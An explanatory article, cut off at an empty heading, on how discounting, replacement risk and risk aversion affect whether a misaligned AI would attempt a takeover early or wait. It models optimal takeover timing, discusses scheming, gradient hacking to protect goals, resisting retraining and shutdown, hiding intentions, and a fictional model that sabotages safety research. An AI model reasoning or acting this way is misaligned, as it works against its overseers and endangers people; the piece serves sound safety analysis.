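# AI discount rates and risk-taking: whether AI systems would gamble more readily than humans

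## What discounting and risk-taking mean for an AI

A discount rate measures how much less an agent values an outcome because it comes later. Economists use it to describe how people save and borrow, and computer scientists build a version of it into systems that learn from rewards. In AI safety, it bears on whether an AI with its own goals would gamble. A gamble here is an irreversible attempt at a large gain in which the agent loses most of what it has if it fails. Researchers most often discuss takeover attempts, in which an AI tries to seize lasting control from humans. They usually have in mind a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

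Suppose two misaligned AIs both want to make paperclips, and each has a 10% chance of seizing control today. One cares only about paperclips made this month, the other about paperclips made at any time in the next thousand years. The first would gain little by trying, since a month of control yields few paperclips, but it would lose only a few weeks of output if it failed. The second could gain a thousand years of production, but it can also wait for better odds, provided nobody shuts it down first.

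*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that can either live with the risk of shutdown or confront the humans who control it. A misaligned agent in this model gains from confrontation only if its patience exceeds a threshold. *Can the AI afford to wait*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the dangers of waiting might lead an AI to strike early, while it is still weak. The two arguments are compatible because "impatience" can refer to several quantities that can vary independently.

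### How delay reduces value

The standard form of discounting is exponential. Pure time preference, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which an agent values an outcome less solely because it comes later. An outcome t years away keeps a fraction e^(−ρt) of its value. At ρ = 5%, a paperclip ten years away is worth 61% as much as one today, and a paperclip a century away is worth 0.7% as much. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the economics, uses the version that compounds once a year, 1/(1 + ρ)^t. By that formula, someone who values 100 widgets now the same as 120 in a year has a rate of 20%.

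In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, the designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent with γ near zero short-sighted, while an agent with γ near one gives later rewards more weight. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), which *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with imperfect models, uses as the effective planning horizon. So γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps and γ = 0.999 gives 1,000. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value. The horizon can be converted to calendar time only once someone fixes the length of a step. If a step is one day, γ = 0.99 leaves under 3% of a reward's value after a year. If a step is one second, the effective horizon at the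 same γ is less than two minutes.

A time horizon in the strict sense is a hard cut-off, the point in the future beyond which outcomes do not count for the agent. The AI that cares only about this month has one. How much an AI has to lose depends on whether its cut-off is fixed or moves with the date. An AI that cares about December and nothing after has almost nothing left to lose by the evening of 31 December, but if it cares about the next thirty days, whatever today's date, it always has thirty days at stake. A moving cut-off also makes the AI's plans inconsistent. Today it places no value on a project that pays off 31 days from now, but tomorrow it will consider the same project worth finishing. *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning, treats this as a general problem that arises whenever an agent discounts by delay and the weights do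 not fall geometrically (by the same proportion at each step).

Humans and animals seem to discount inconsistently, preferring different options as the same rewards get closer. Hyperbolic discounting fits experiments on people, monkeys, rats and pigeons better than exponential discounting does. Under hyperbolic discounting, an amount A after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD), which falls steeply at first and slowly later. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million. If the same sums were offered in 365 and 366 days, many would wait the extra day. Setting k to 0.2 per day reproduces both choices. Tomorrow's $1.1 million is worth about $917,000 today, less than the million in hand, but a year out the two offers are worth roughly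 $13,500 and $14,800. Under exponential discounting, an extra day always reduces value by the same proportion, so the preference cannot flip.

### Three reasons to want things sooner

An agent that takes the smaller, sooner reward may not be impatient. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, and "time preference" only for the preference for having utility now rather than later. The Scottish economist John Rae recognized this difference in 1834. He wrote that sailors, soldiers and people in unhealthy climates are spendthrifts, but that the same people live economically once they move somewhere safe. They become thrifty because they are more likely to live to enjoy their savings, not because their taste for the present has changed.

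For an agent in general, call this the loss hazard, h: the yearly chance that it loses its opportunity to act, for instance because somebody replaces, retrains or shuts it down. Fedus and colleagues, following the theorist Peter Sozou, show how such a hazard turns into discounting. If the hazard is constant, the agent's chance of still being there after t years is e^(−ht). A reward it can collect only by surviving is worth that fraction of its face value (for an agent that is neutral about risk). Multiply by the weight from pure time preference and the exponents add:

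e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ + h)t)

The effective discount rate, r = ρ + h, determines how the agent weighs acting now against acting later. Here h is a continuous rate, but at small values it nearly equals the yearly chance of loss. An AI with ρ = 1% that expects no risk of replacement gives an outcome ten years away 90% of its full weight. Adding a loss hazard of 10% a year lowers the weight to 33%, though the AI is as patient as before. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly concludes that a selfish person with no other reason to discount has a discount rate equal to the risk of individual death plus the risk of human extinction.

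*Can the AI afford to wait* lists two kinds of source for an AI's loss hazard. Training may alter the AI's goal, by accident or because developers are trying to correct it. The developers may also abandon the model for reasons that have little to do with it, such as a better model appearing or the board firing the chief executive. The essay suggests, tentatively, that training is the larger danger. On this view, an AI can lose its chance to achieve its goal even if the model runs for years, because training may have given it a different goal. The loss is only partial if the two goals are close.

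Although ρ and h add together, the distinction matters because h depends on the agent's circumstances, which the agent can try to change. Disabling the off switch lowers h but does not change ρ. In the formal model of confrontation, the agent fights humans to lower h by removing the risk of shutdown.

An AI may also be unsure what its loss hazard is. Each year it survives is some evidence that the hazard is low, so the discount it applies to each further year shrinks. Sozou proved that if an agent's guesses about the hazard follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the averaged survival curve is exactly the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt). Suppose the guesses average 20% a year. An outcome fifty years away keeps 9% of its value, against about 0.005% if the agent knew the hazard to be 20%. So an AI that has no pure time preference, but doesn't know how often its developer replaces models, could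 produce the curve that psychologists find in people. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* says that Sozou's account attributes a steep curve to "precaution" and leaves no role for a dislike of waiting.

The third reason is distrust, where the agent expects to be around but doubts that it will get the reward. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of a debtor who defaults and a rival that raids an animal's food store. If the chance of default is constant over time, the discount curve is again exponential, and nobody could tell distrust from impatience by looking at the agent's choices. Frederick and colleagues describe a study in which a "financially solid" institute, temporarily short of funds, owed the participants money, and the participants named the later sum that would make up for the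 delay. Their answers implied discount rates of 9% to 60% a year. Frederick and colleagues thought that possibly no pure time preference would remain after removing the effects of doubts about payment, inflation and similar factors.

Distrust need not grow with delay. An AI that expects humans to keep half their promises will take 60 now over 100 next week, and also over 100 in ten years, even if ρ and h are low. A record of kept promises could reverse these choices without changing ρ or h. This matters for proposals to pay AIs for cooperating. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which makes such a proposal, concedes that an AI might not believe an offer of half the universe.

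### Risk aversion

The same report gives an example of risk aversion, which means preferring a sure amount to a bet with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff. A risk-averse AI would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the bet pays $50 on average. The usual explanation is a curved utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the amount, the sure $40 has a utility of about 6.3, while the bet has an expected utility of half of 10, which is 5. The bet is then only as good as a sure $25, which economists call its certainty equivalent. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, classify an agent as risk-neutral if its certainty equivalent equals the average payoff, risk-averse if it is lower, and risk-seeking if it is higher.

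If we assume for simplicity that a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing and no second opportunity, a risk-neutral AI with a 10% chance of success tries if success would bring more than ten times what it has now. An AI with square-root utility tries only if success would bring more than a hundred times what it has now. The AI applies discounting earlier in the calculation, when it works out how much a thousand years of control is worth today.

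Discounting and attitudes toward risk are easy to confuse, because a curved utility function can look like impatience. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 now and $200 in a year. In dollars, that is a discount rate of 100%. But if utility is the square root of the amount, $200 brings only 1.41 times the utility of $100, so the person discounts utility at 41%. Mikaelson and colleagues also caution that someone who turns down a small chance of a fortune may dislike risk, or may just have no use for a fortune. Economic models often use one number to represent both motives.

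### Why patience and caution are different properties

These definitions allow ρ to vary independently of the shape of the utility function. An agent can weigh the year 3000 as heavily as tomorrow and still refuse any bet with a real chance of ruin, or it can disregard everything after this week and risk all it has on one bet. However, the standard economic model does link risk and time in one way, by using a single utility function both for choices between safe and risky payments and for choices about spreading payments over time.

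Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, tested that link on 80 students in San Diego. Each student repeatedly divided 100 tokens between a payment a week away and one four or eight weeks later, with later tokens usually worth more. Both payments were certain in one condition, and each had an independent 50% chance of arriving in another. Under the standard model, students should choose identically in both conditions, since halving both chances leaves their ratio the same. But 85% of the students chose differently. Students put all their tokens on one date in about 81% of the divisions under certainty, but in only 26% under risk. The estimated discount rate was around 30% a year in both conditions, but the estimated utility function was strongly curved under risk and only slightly curved under certainty.

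Some of what looks like impatience may be a preference for certainty. In a further comparison, students favoured the sooner payment more than the standard model allows when only that payment was certain, and they favoured the later payment when only that one was certain. Present bias, the tendency to overvalue whatever is available right away, cannot explain this because the sooner payment was always a week off. In an older experiment that Frederick and colleagues report, 82% of respondents preferred 100 florins now to 110 in a month, but only 39% did when each sum had a 50% chance of being paid.

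Cheung (2015), in a comment on *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, found that the effect vanished when participants chose from a list of prices, and halved when a single lottery decided both payments. With two separate lotteries, participants can hedge by splitting their tokens, which explains at least part of the effect. Andreoni and Sprenger (2015) maintained in their reply that measured risk preferences cannot stand in for the wish to smooth payments over time. The dispute is about whether describing people's choices takes one utility function or two. Even if Cheung is right that one is enough, the discount rate is still a separate number, so finding that an AI is patient would not show whether it is cautious.

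### The discount rate of a system that was never given one

Designers choose γ when they train a system by reinforcement learning, but the finished system need not weigh outcomes by it. A language model, which learns largely by predicting text, may contain no number that corresponds to ρ. Saying that such a system has a discount rate of 10% means that its choices look like those of an agent with that rate. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, frame this as a fitting problem. The value of an option is its reward times a weight that depends on the delay, and the researcher looks for the weights that best reproduce the model's choices. They say it is an open question whether the hyperbolic curve that fits people's choices also fits those of language models.

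A summary of this kind can fail, and for people it often does. In one study that Frederick and colleagues cite, the median respondent said that $10,000 in thirty years would be as good as $100 today. Asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, respondents gave a median answer of $50. The first answer implies a discount rate of about 17% a year and the second about 2%, and there is no more reason to treat one as the true rate than the other. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that language models' time preferences are also unstable across contexts, while Mikaelson and colleagues report that newer models handle risk more consistently than older ones.

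A rough summary of an AI's risk preferences is enough for some purposes. Forethought allows that a misaligned AI's preferences may be messy and depend on context, and asks only that the AI generally prefer a high chance of a modest payment to a small chance of conquest. But that preference has to hold when the AI actually faces the choice, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers to questions about lotteries may not predict what it does when it acts on its own.

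## How impatience can make an AI gamble early

A misaligned AI that waits until it is strong enough to overcome human resistance may not last that long. If its opportunity could disappear first, it might do better to try while its odds are still poor. Writers on AI risk nevertheless usually expect such an AI to wait. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes a system that performs well in training only because this serves its own goal, and predicts that it will defect once it no longer needs to perform well to reach that goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly expects an AI to turn on humans when it judges itself strong enough to overcome their resistance.

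### When waiting stops paying

A simple model illustrates the choice. Let p(t) be the chance that a takeover attempt t years from now would succeed, and suppose that this chance rises as the AI becomes more capable. Count success as 1 and failure as 0, and assume that the AI gets nothing it values before the attempt. At an effective discount rate r, an attempt planned for year t is worth this much today:

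V(t) = e^(−rt) × p(t)

Waiting longer raises p(t) but shrinks e^(−rt). Differentiating shows which effect is larger:

V′(t) = e^(−rt) × [p′(t) − r·p(t)]

The exponential is always positive, so the plan gains value from delay as long as p′(t) is greater than r·p(t). If the odds improve quickly at first and then more slowly, the best date is the one at which

p′(t)/p(t) = r

The left side is the proportional growth rate of the odds. An AI with r = 5% would wait a year for its odds to rise from 10% to 12%, a proportional gain of 20%, but not for them to rise from 50% to 52%, a gain of only 4%. The size of the prize cancels out because the model assumes the AI has nothing to lose.

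Now suppose p(t) = 1 − e^(−0.5t). The odds start at zero, and the remaining gap to certainty shrinks by about 39% each year. Then p′(t) = 0.5 × (1 − p), so the rule becomes 0.5 × (1 − p)/p = r. The AI therefore acts once its odds reach 0.5/(0.5 + r).

| Effective discount rate r | When the AI acts | Its chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a year | after 4.8 years | 91% |
| 0.5 a year | after 1.4 years | 50% |
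| 5 a year | after ten weeks | 9% |

At r = 5, a plan loses half its value every seven weeks, so even fast improvement soon fails to make up for the delay. At r = 0.05, the AI is much less impatient, but it still doesn't wait for certainty. Getting from 91% to 95% would take another 1.2 years, which would improve its odds by 4.5%, but discounting would reduce the plan's value by almost 6%.

How the odds of success change over time matters as much as r. If they never change, p′(t)/p(t) is zero and the AI has no reason to delay. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* reaches this result by assuming that confrontation always succeeds, at a fixed penalty, so its agent confronts humans immediately or never. According to a footnote, the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the odds.

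A sudden jump in the odds has the opposite effect. Suppose an AI's chance of success will stay at 1% until a breakthrough in two years raises it to 60%. With no pure time preference, the AI would wait even at a loss hazard of 2 a year. It would have only about a 1.8% chance of lasting the two years, but 60% of that is about 1.1%, which is still slightly better than 1%.

### How replacement hurries a patient AI

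The rule depends only on the sum r = ρ + h, so an AI with no pure time preference and a loss hazard of 0.5 a year acts at the same time as an AI that has a pure time preference of 0.5 a year and expects to run forever. Both act after 1.4 years, at even odds. In reinforcement learning, Fedus and colleagues similarly interpret the discount factor γ as the chance that an episode continues for another step.

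The two AIs plan alike, but the impatient one is more likely to succeed. It always reaches its chosen date, so it succeeds half the time. The patient one has a 50% chance of losing its opportunity before then, which cuts its overall chance of success to 25%. If r consists entirely of loss hazard, raising r from 0.05 to 5 lowers the chance that the AI ever succeeds from 72% to 3.5%, but raises the chance that it tries and fails from 7% to 35%. In this model, a developer who replaces its AIs more often faces fewer successful takeovers and more failed ones.

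A known replacement date makes the pressure to gamble more abrupt. An AI with no pure time preference and no other hazard would wait until its last day and then gamble, whatever its odds. On the same curve, its chance of success would be 12% after a three-month wait and 39% after a year.

Human suspicion can raise the hazard too. The formal model of confrontation holds the probability of shutdown fixed, but the paper notes that an agent expecting an imminent human attack would have more incentive to fight, because the expectation effectively raises that probability. If a developer responds to signs of misalignment by scheduling a shutdown, it could therefore prompt an earlier attempt, provided the AI finds out and can still act.

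### Goal change as a reason to hurry

The Effective Altruism Forum essay on whether an AI can safely wait applies this reasoning to a system still in training. The AI knows that it is a neural network, has worked out how to score well, and has a goal that means nothing to humans. People would hardly care if training replaced that goal with another meaningless one, but for the AI it would be a catastrophe. According to the essay, the AI would weigh the rate of "goal decay" against the rate at which its chances improve and choose a compromise date, which is the rule p′(t)/p(t) = r in words.

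The essay concludes that the first AI to attempt a takeover may be weaker than people tend to imagine. It could be below human level at many mental tasks and far above it at others, with some of the odd failings of current language models. To make an attempt, an AI must see that takeover would serve its goal and be confident enough of success. An AI might see this long before it is that confident, and the essay leaves open what the AI would do in the meantime. It might negotiate or just hide its intentions.

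People disagree about whether training would change the goal. One argument against is that an AI already doing whatever earns a high score gets the same score whatever its ultimate goal, so training puts no pressure on that goal to change. The essay's reply is that training then puts no pressure on the goal to stay the same either. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs would feign good behaviour in training to gain power later, raises the same problem. If wanting paperclips and wanting staples both lead an AI to feign good behaviour, training could turn one goal into the other without affecting performance.

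Carlsmith also offers the analogy of an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away at the end. Meanwhile, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Carlsmith doubts that the altruist would emerge with better technique but the same values. A love of well-stacked bricks seems at least as likely. The analogy is persuasive if an AI's goals are closely connected to its skills and habits, but much less so if the goal is in a separate part of the system that training can leave unchanged.

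An AI might try to protect its goal deliberately, for example by arranging its own workings so that any change to the goal would hurt its performance. Researchers call this gradient hacking. Carlsmith thinks it would be hard for any model that is not wildly superhuman. In the essay's argument, training gives an AI no reason to rush if it can protect its goal before it can attempt a takeover, and can keep improving while it does so.

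Goal change may also be partial. Carlsmith's example is a paperclip maximizer that training turns into a maximizer of blue paperclips. The original AI would still want its altered self to gain power, since blue paperclips are paperclips, though some resources would now go to paint. In the model, if each loss event leaves the AI's prospects worth a fraction q of what they were, the effective discount rate r becomes ρ + (1 − q)h. With no pure time preference and h = 0.5, an AI that expects each change to destroy everything it values acts after 1.4 years. If it expects to keep 90% of the value each time, r falls to 0.05 and it waits 4.8 years. Even a modest disagreement about how far training shifts goals can therefore greatly change the predicted timing.

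However, small changes add up. The essay points out that an AI might plan to tolerate some drift and act before it goes too far, but halfway through a large change, the altered AI will see the remaining change as small and may no longer want to act. An AI that foresees this has a reason to act before the drift begins.

All of this assumes that an AI would mind having its goal changed. The philosophy paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this, rejecting the common argument that rational agents will guard their goals against change because doing so helps them fulfil those goals. If the paper is right, goal change adds little to the pressure on an AI to act early. The essay's other hazard, that the project ends for outside reasons, would remain. The AI can do little about that hazard, so it limits how long even a well-protected AI can wait for its last few percentage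 points.

### When a successor could carry on

An AI loses less by being replaced if the next model has the same goals. Carlsmith imagines a developer that trains a new model every year. In his example, this year's and next year's models cannot escape human control, but the one after that can. This year's model might keep its goal by behaving well in training, but that alone would not pass the goal on to the model that can escape. It would have to influence the training of next year's model, which would have to influence the training of the one after that, all under human monitoring.

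The goals might also match without any effort, because a developer tends to reuse similar designs and data. Carlsmith expects successive models to have values much closer to each other's than to any given human's, and finds this one of the more worrying reasons an AI might cooperate with a later takeover. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is more doubtful in *Making deals with early schemers*. It notes that an AI that cares about itself in particular gains nothing from a successor that is selfish in the same way. It also argues that two misaligned AIs are unlikely to share a goal if training picks goals more or less at random from the many compatible with good performance. An early AI would also struggle to instil its goal in a successor, since it would have to do in secret what its own developer had failed to do openly.

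The same piece contains a fictional case of an AI that stays quiet. In March 2028 a misaligned model, CoCo-Q, does most of the software engineering at a leading lab. It would like to seize power but knows it is too weak. It sabotages some safety research and finds several security holes, but none of the holes offers a good enough chance to justify the risk of detection, so it never attempts a takeover. Its successor, CoCo-R, is deployed that December, and a takeover eventually follows.

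In the simple model, CoCo-Q should try before its replacement arrives, however bad its odds. In the story, it holds back because it has something to lose if the attempt fails. Suppose that it has a 1% chance of success, that its successor would have a 30% chance if humans suspected nothing, and that CoCo-Q values its successor's victory at a tenth of its own. Staying quiet is then worth 3% of the value of its own victory, three times as much as trying. If CoCo-Q placed no value on its successor's goal, trying would look better. Redwood suggests that developers could vary the training data between generations so that misaligned models are less likely to share goals. That would make it harder for models to cooperate across generations, but it would also remove one of an early model's reasons to hold back.

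Some AIs would have no interest in a successor. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes systems that want only the reward for their current actions, so even copies of the same model generally have no common goal. Such a system would gain nothing from a takeover that takes months, even if it were certain to be replaced.

### What a weak AI could do instead

The essay mostly considers whether an AI would attempt a takeover or bide its time. A commenter on the Forum objected that people with unusual goals rarely contemplate world conquest and instead trade, seek legal rights, or try to persuade others. An AI could do the same, and its arguments might continue to win support after its developer had deleted it. The essay's author found this sensible and conceded that takeover is much less appealing to an AI that is unlikely to succeed.

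In the model, this objection appears strongest for the most impatient AIs. At r = 0.05, the best takeover plan has a present value of 72% of the prize, so few safe alternatives could compete with it. At r = 5, the plan is worth only 3.5% of the prize, and a risk-neutral AI would prefer any immediate alternative worth more than that. Impatience therefore makes an AI more willing to give up on takeover, even though it also makes the AI less willing to wait for good odds.

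Carlsmith's examples support the same conclusion. An AI that cares about gold coins over the next six months has no reason to prepare for an escape that will become possible only in a year. It may go after coins now and let training modify it as a result. An AI that wants at least one paperclip might make a dozen immediately, since a small chance of controlling galaxies would add little. This kind of impatience leads to minor and probably visible misbehaviour. Carlsmith adds that fast AI progress may shorten the wait for an opportunity enough to fit within even a short horizon. For an AI that can get nothing it wants in its present position, even a poor chance of power may be the best option.

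Bargaining is another alternative. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein observes that fighting destroys resources, so both sides would do better to agree on a division. Agreement becomes difficult when one side is growing stronger, because each side can expect the terms to change later. An AI whose odds of winning rise every month has trouble promising to keep today's deal. By contrast, Redwood Research thinks an AI whose developer will soon replace it might make a good partner for a deal, because its own prospects are poor and its knowledge could help humans contain later models.

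### Whether early AIs would reason this way

The act-or-wait rule describes an AI that estimates its odds, its loss hazard and the likely drift of its goal, and then picks the best date to act. One person who replied to the essay doubted that the earliest AIs capable of a takeover would be so careful, and expected some to break out too early and others to wait too long by their own standards.

Another commenter expected reckless acts only from AIs with almost no hope of success. This commenter thought that by the time a system has more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity, it will reason well enough to time its attempt sensibly. The first commenter agreed about the AI's general understanding of the world, but not about how it relates to its own values and future selves. Developers train models on coding and research problems, and a model that is good at those may not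 be good at deciding how much to sacrifice for a later version of itself.

Training might even lead an AI to underestimate its loss hazard. Carlsmith discusses the possibility that a model comes to believe that good behaviour will preserve its goal, whether or not this is true, because models with that belief score better. If the belief is false, the AI would wait while training changed its goal. A third reply to the essay predicted the opposite mistake, that overconfident AIs would attack too early. The effect of overconfidence depends on its form. An AI that believes its chance of success is double the true value at every date will choose the same date as a well-informed one, because doubling p(t) leaves p′(t)/p(t) unchanged. But it will think an attempt is twice as valuable as it is, and may turn down a safe alternative that a better-informed AI would take.

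## How patience can make a gamble more attractive

In the act-or-wait model, the AI could lose only its opportunity to attack, and it got what it wanted as soon as it won. Neither assumption is very realistic. An AI that cooperates with its developer may get some of what it wants every day, and would lose that if it attacked and failed. An AI that wants paperclips may need years after winning to build the factories that make them. A very impatient AI cares little about what those factories will produce, so although impatience can make an AI attack sooner, it can also make an attack not worth the trouble.

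### The size of the prize and the wait for it

Suppose cooperation brings the AI a steady c a year for as long as it keeps its position. Adding up all future years, each with a weight of e^(−(ρ + h)t), gives a present value of c/(ρ + h). A takeover attempt succeeds with probability p. Success brings a larger flow w, which begins after d years and then lasts forever, because nobody can replace the AI any more. Failure brings nothing. A risk-neutral AI gambles if

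p × e^(−ρd) × w/ρ > c/(ρ + h)

In a secure position, where h is zero, the ρ in the two denominators cancels, leaving p × e^(−ρd) × w > c. If the benefits of victory also began immediately, ρ would disappear, and an AI that cares about the next thousand years would accept the same odds as one that cares mostly about next week, because patience increases the potential gain and the potential loss in the same proportion. Patience makes a difference here only because the benefits of victory arrive later than those of cooperation.

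Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of success, control is worth 1,000 times as much per year as cooperation, and the prize takes five years to arrive. The condition becomes 100 × e^(−5ρ) > 1, so the AI gambles only if ρ is below about 0.92 a year. The gamble is worth 78 times as much as cooperation at ρ = 0.05, eight times as much at ρ = 0.5, and two thirds as much at ρ = 1.

A rate of 0.92 halves the value of an outcome for every nine months of delay, so only a very impatient AI would decline a gamble with so large a prize. If control were worth only 20 times as much as cooperation, the threshold would fall to 0.14. The threshold also depends on the delay. If the original prize arrived within a month, even an AI that halved the value of outcomes every five days would take the gamble.

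The formal model of confrontation has a patience threshold for a similar reason: the penalty for fighting comes first and the benefit later.

### Why the effect of impatience changes direction

In this case, the AI chooses when to act. Its chance of success rises along the same curve as before, p(t) = 1 − e^(−0.5t), and it keeps collecting c while it waits. The prize is again 1,000c a year after a five-year delay, and h is zero.

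| Pure time preference ρ | Lowest odds at which trying beats cooperating forever | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a year | 0.13% | waits 4.8 years, for odds of about 91% |
| 0.5 a year | 1.2% | acts after 1.4 years, at odds of about 50% |
| 2 a year | none | never tries |

The first two rows repeat the earlier result because c is too small relative to the prize to change the best date noticeably. In the third row, the delay removes the temptation to gamble, because at ρ = 2 even a certain victory is worth less than a twentieth as much as cooperation.

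Between these rows, the odds at which the AI acts fall to a minimum of about 41% near ρ = 0.87, then rise again. Above ρ = 1.38, the AI would not act at any odds. Making a patient AI somewhat less patient would therefore make it act sooner, and only a much larger reduction in patience would prevent the attempt. This complicates proposals to use short time horizons as a safety measure.

### Long-term goals in an insecure position

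A loss hazard changes the comparison, because success would end it. Dividing the value of the gamble by the value of cooperation gives

p × e^(−ρd) × (w/c) × (ρ + h)/ρ

The hazard multiplies the relative value of seizing control by the last factor. This factor is 1 for an AI in a secure position. With h = 0.5, it is 51 for an AI with ρ = 0.01, but only 2 for an AI with ρ = 0.5.

Without any hazard, the patient AI values a permanent flow at 100 times its yearly amount. The hazard cuts this to about two years' worth, and a successful takeover would restore the other 98 years. The impatient AI values the same flow at only two years' worth even without the hazard. The hazard reduces that to one, so the impatient AI has much less to regain through a takeover.

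An AI in this position might gamble even if control brought it nothing except security. If w equals c and there is no delay, the patient AI gambles whenever its chance of success is above 2%, while the impatient one requires at least a 50% chance. A secure AI would have no reason to gamble. So an AI that is content with its present work may still be dangerous if it cares about the distant future and expects its developer to replace it soon.

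With the larger prize and the five-year delay, the patient but insecure AI would accept odds of about 1 in 50,000 if it expected them never to improve. Few people would stake everything on such a chance. The model produces this result because it assumes risk neutrality, so a large enough prize makes up for almost any probability of failure.

The factor of 51 also depends on the assumption that a victorious AI is perfectly safe. It might face rebellion, rival AIs or faults in its own copies. If a hazard of 5% a year remained after success, the factor would fall to 8.5 for the patient AI and 1.8 for the impatient one. This assumption matters most for patient AIs because they expect to collect the prize for so long.

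Frequent replacement therefore gives AIs with long-term goals less to lose by fighting, a drawback missing from the act-or-wait model. Reducing h from 0.5 to 0.05 would lower the factor for the patient AI from 51 to 6.

### Do most goals favour power?

These calculations assume that control is worth much more to the AI than cooperation. Researchers have proved several theorems meant to show that something similar holds for most possible goals. The theorems are part of the debate about instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money or staying alive, are useful for almost any final goal. In these theorems, the discount factor γ represents patience.

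*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019) studies agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. It defines a state's power as the agent's average ability to achieve randomly chosen goals from there. Formally, power is (1 − γ)/γ times the average, over all goals, of the value of acting optimally from that state minus the reward for being there now. Subtracting that reward removes the present, which the agent cannot change, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps power finite as γ approaches 1.

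A small example shows what γ does. An agent can go directly to an end state and stay there forever, or step into a corridor and then choose among three other end states. Each state, including the corridor, has a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the agent knows the rewards. It prefers the corridor if

(1 − γ) × (corridor's reward) + γ × (best of the three) > (reward of the single end state)

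When γ is near 1, the one step in the corridor hardly matters. The best of the four end states is equally likely to be any of them, so the agent prefers the corridor 3/4 of the time. When γ is near 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent compares the corridor itself with the single end state and prefers the corridor half the time. For values in between, the probability that the agent prefers the corridor is 1/2 + γ/4.

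A longer corridor requires more patience. If the corridor takes ten steps to cross, the agent prefers it 59% of the time at γ = 0.9 and 73% of the time at γ = 0.99. Turner gives a similar example in which an agent can choose between two end states now or among three after a one-step wait. With the same random rewards, the position with three options gives the agent more power only if γ is above 2/3. Turner's calculations suggest the threshold is lower when high rewards are rare, because extra options are then more valuable.

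The example applies to AI if the single end state is shutdown. Turner proves that, as γ approaches 1, the share of goals for which a group of end states is best equals that group's share of all the end states the agent could reach. If 999 other end states are available only to an agent that keeps running, shutdown is best for one goal in a thousand.

In 2021 Turner and four colleagues published a more general version. According to the philosopher David Thorstad, one of its theorems holds at every discount factor γ below 1. If one choice offers a relabelled copy of all the futures that another offers, at least as many goals favour the first choice as the second. But the paper's result about shutdown concerns agents that do not discount at all. The claim closest to takeover, that agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture for γ close to 1.

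The early theorems also assume that the agent acts perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli) extends the argument to agents that make mistakes or see only part of their environment. The extended theory depends on whether changing an agent's goal would redirect its behaviour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) adds that the tendency to seek power becomes stronger as the power at stake increases.

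### Goals that survive training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only goals under which the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal, because developers do not pick an AI's goal at random. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which developers reward an agent for reaching a coin at the end of each level. Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level are both goals that fit this training. If somebody moves the coin, an agent whose goal is to reach the end ignores the coin and runs to the end.

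Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. Any goal that favours shutdown can be turned into a new goal by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to. The new goal fits the training equally well, since the agent never visited either state in training. But it favours continuing, because the agent can collect the reward for that state repeatedly and the reward for shutdown only once. If n states allow such a swap, there are at least n goals that favour continuing for every goal that favours shutdown, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. If n is 9, that is at least 90%.

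Patience increases n because a more patient agent has more distant states that could give it a reason to stay on. A swap works only if the repeated visits, after discounting, count for more than one immediate visit. For a state that the agent can stay in once it arrives, γ must exceed about 0.82 if the agent first reaches it on the tenth step, and about 0.97 if it first reaches it on the hundredth.

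The proof also assumes that training picks at random among the goals that fit, and that the new situation leads to none of the states the agent saw in training. The second assumption is a strong one for a language model that has read about much of human life. Without it, swapping rewards could change what the agent would have done in training, so the new goal might no longer fit.

The designers' γ may also not match the finished system's patience. Turner has since come to regard perfectly reward-seeking behaviour as a misleading way to think about alignment. The theorems are more relevant if γ represents the patience of whatever goals the system has learned.

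### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

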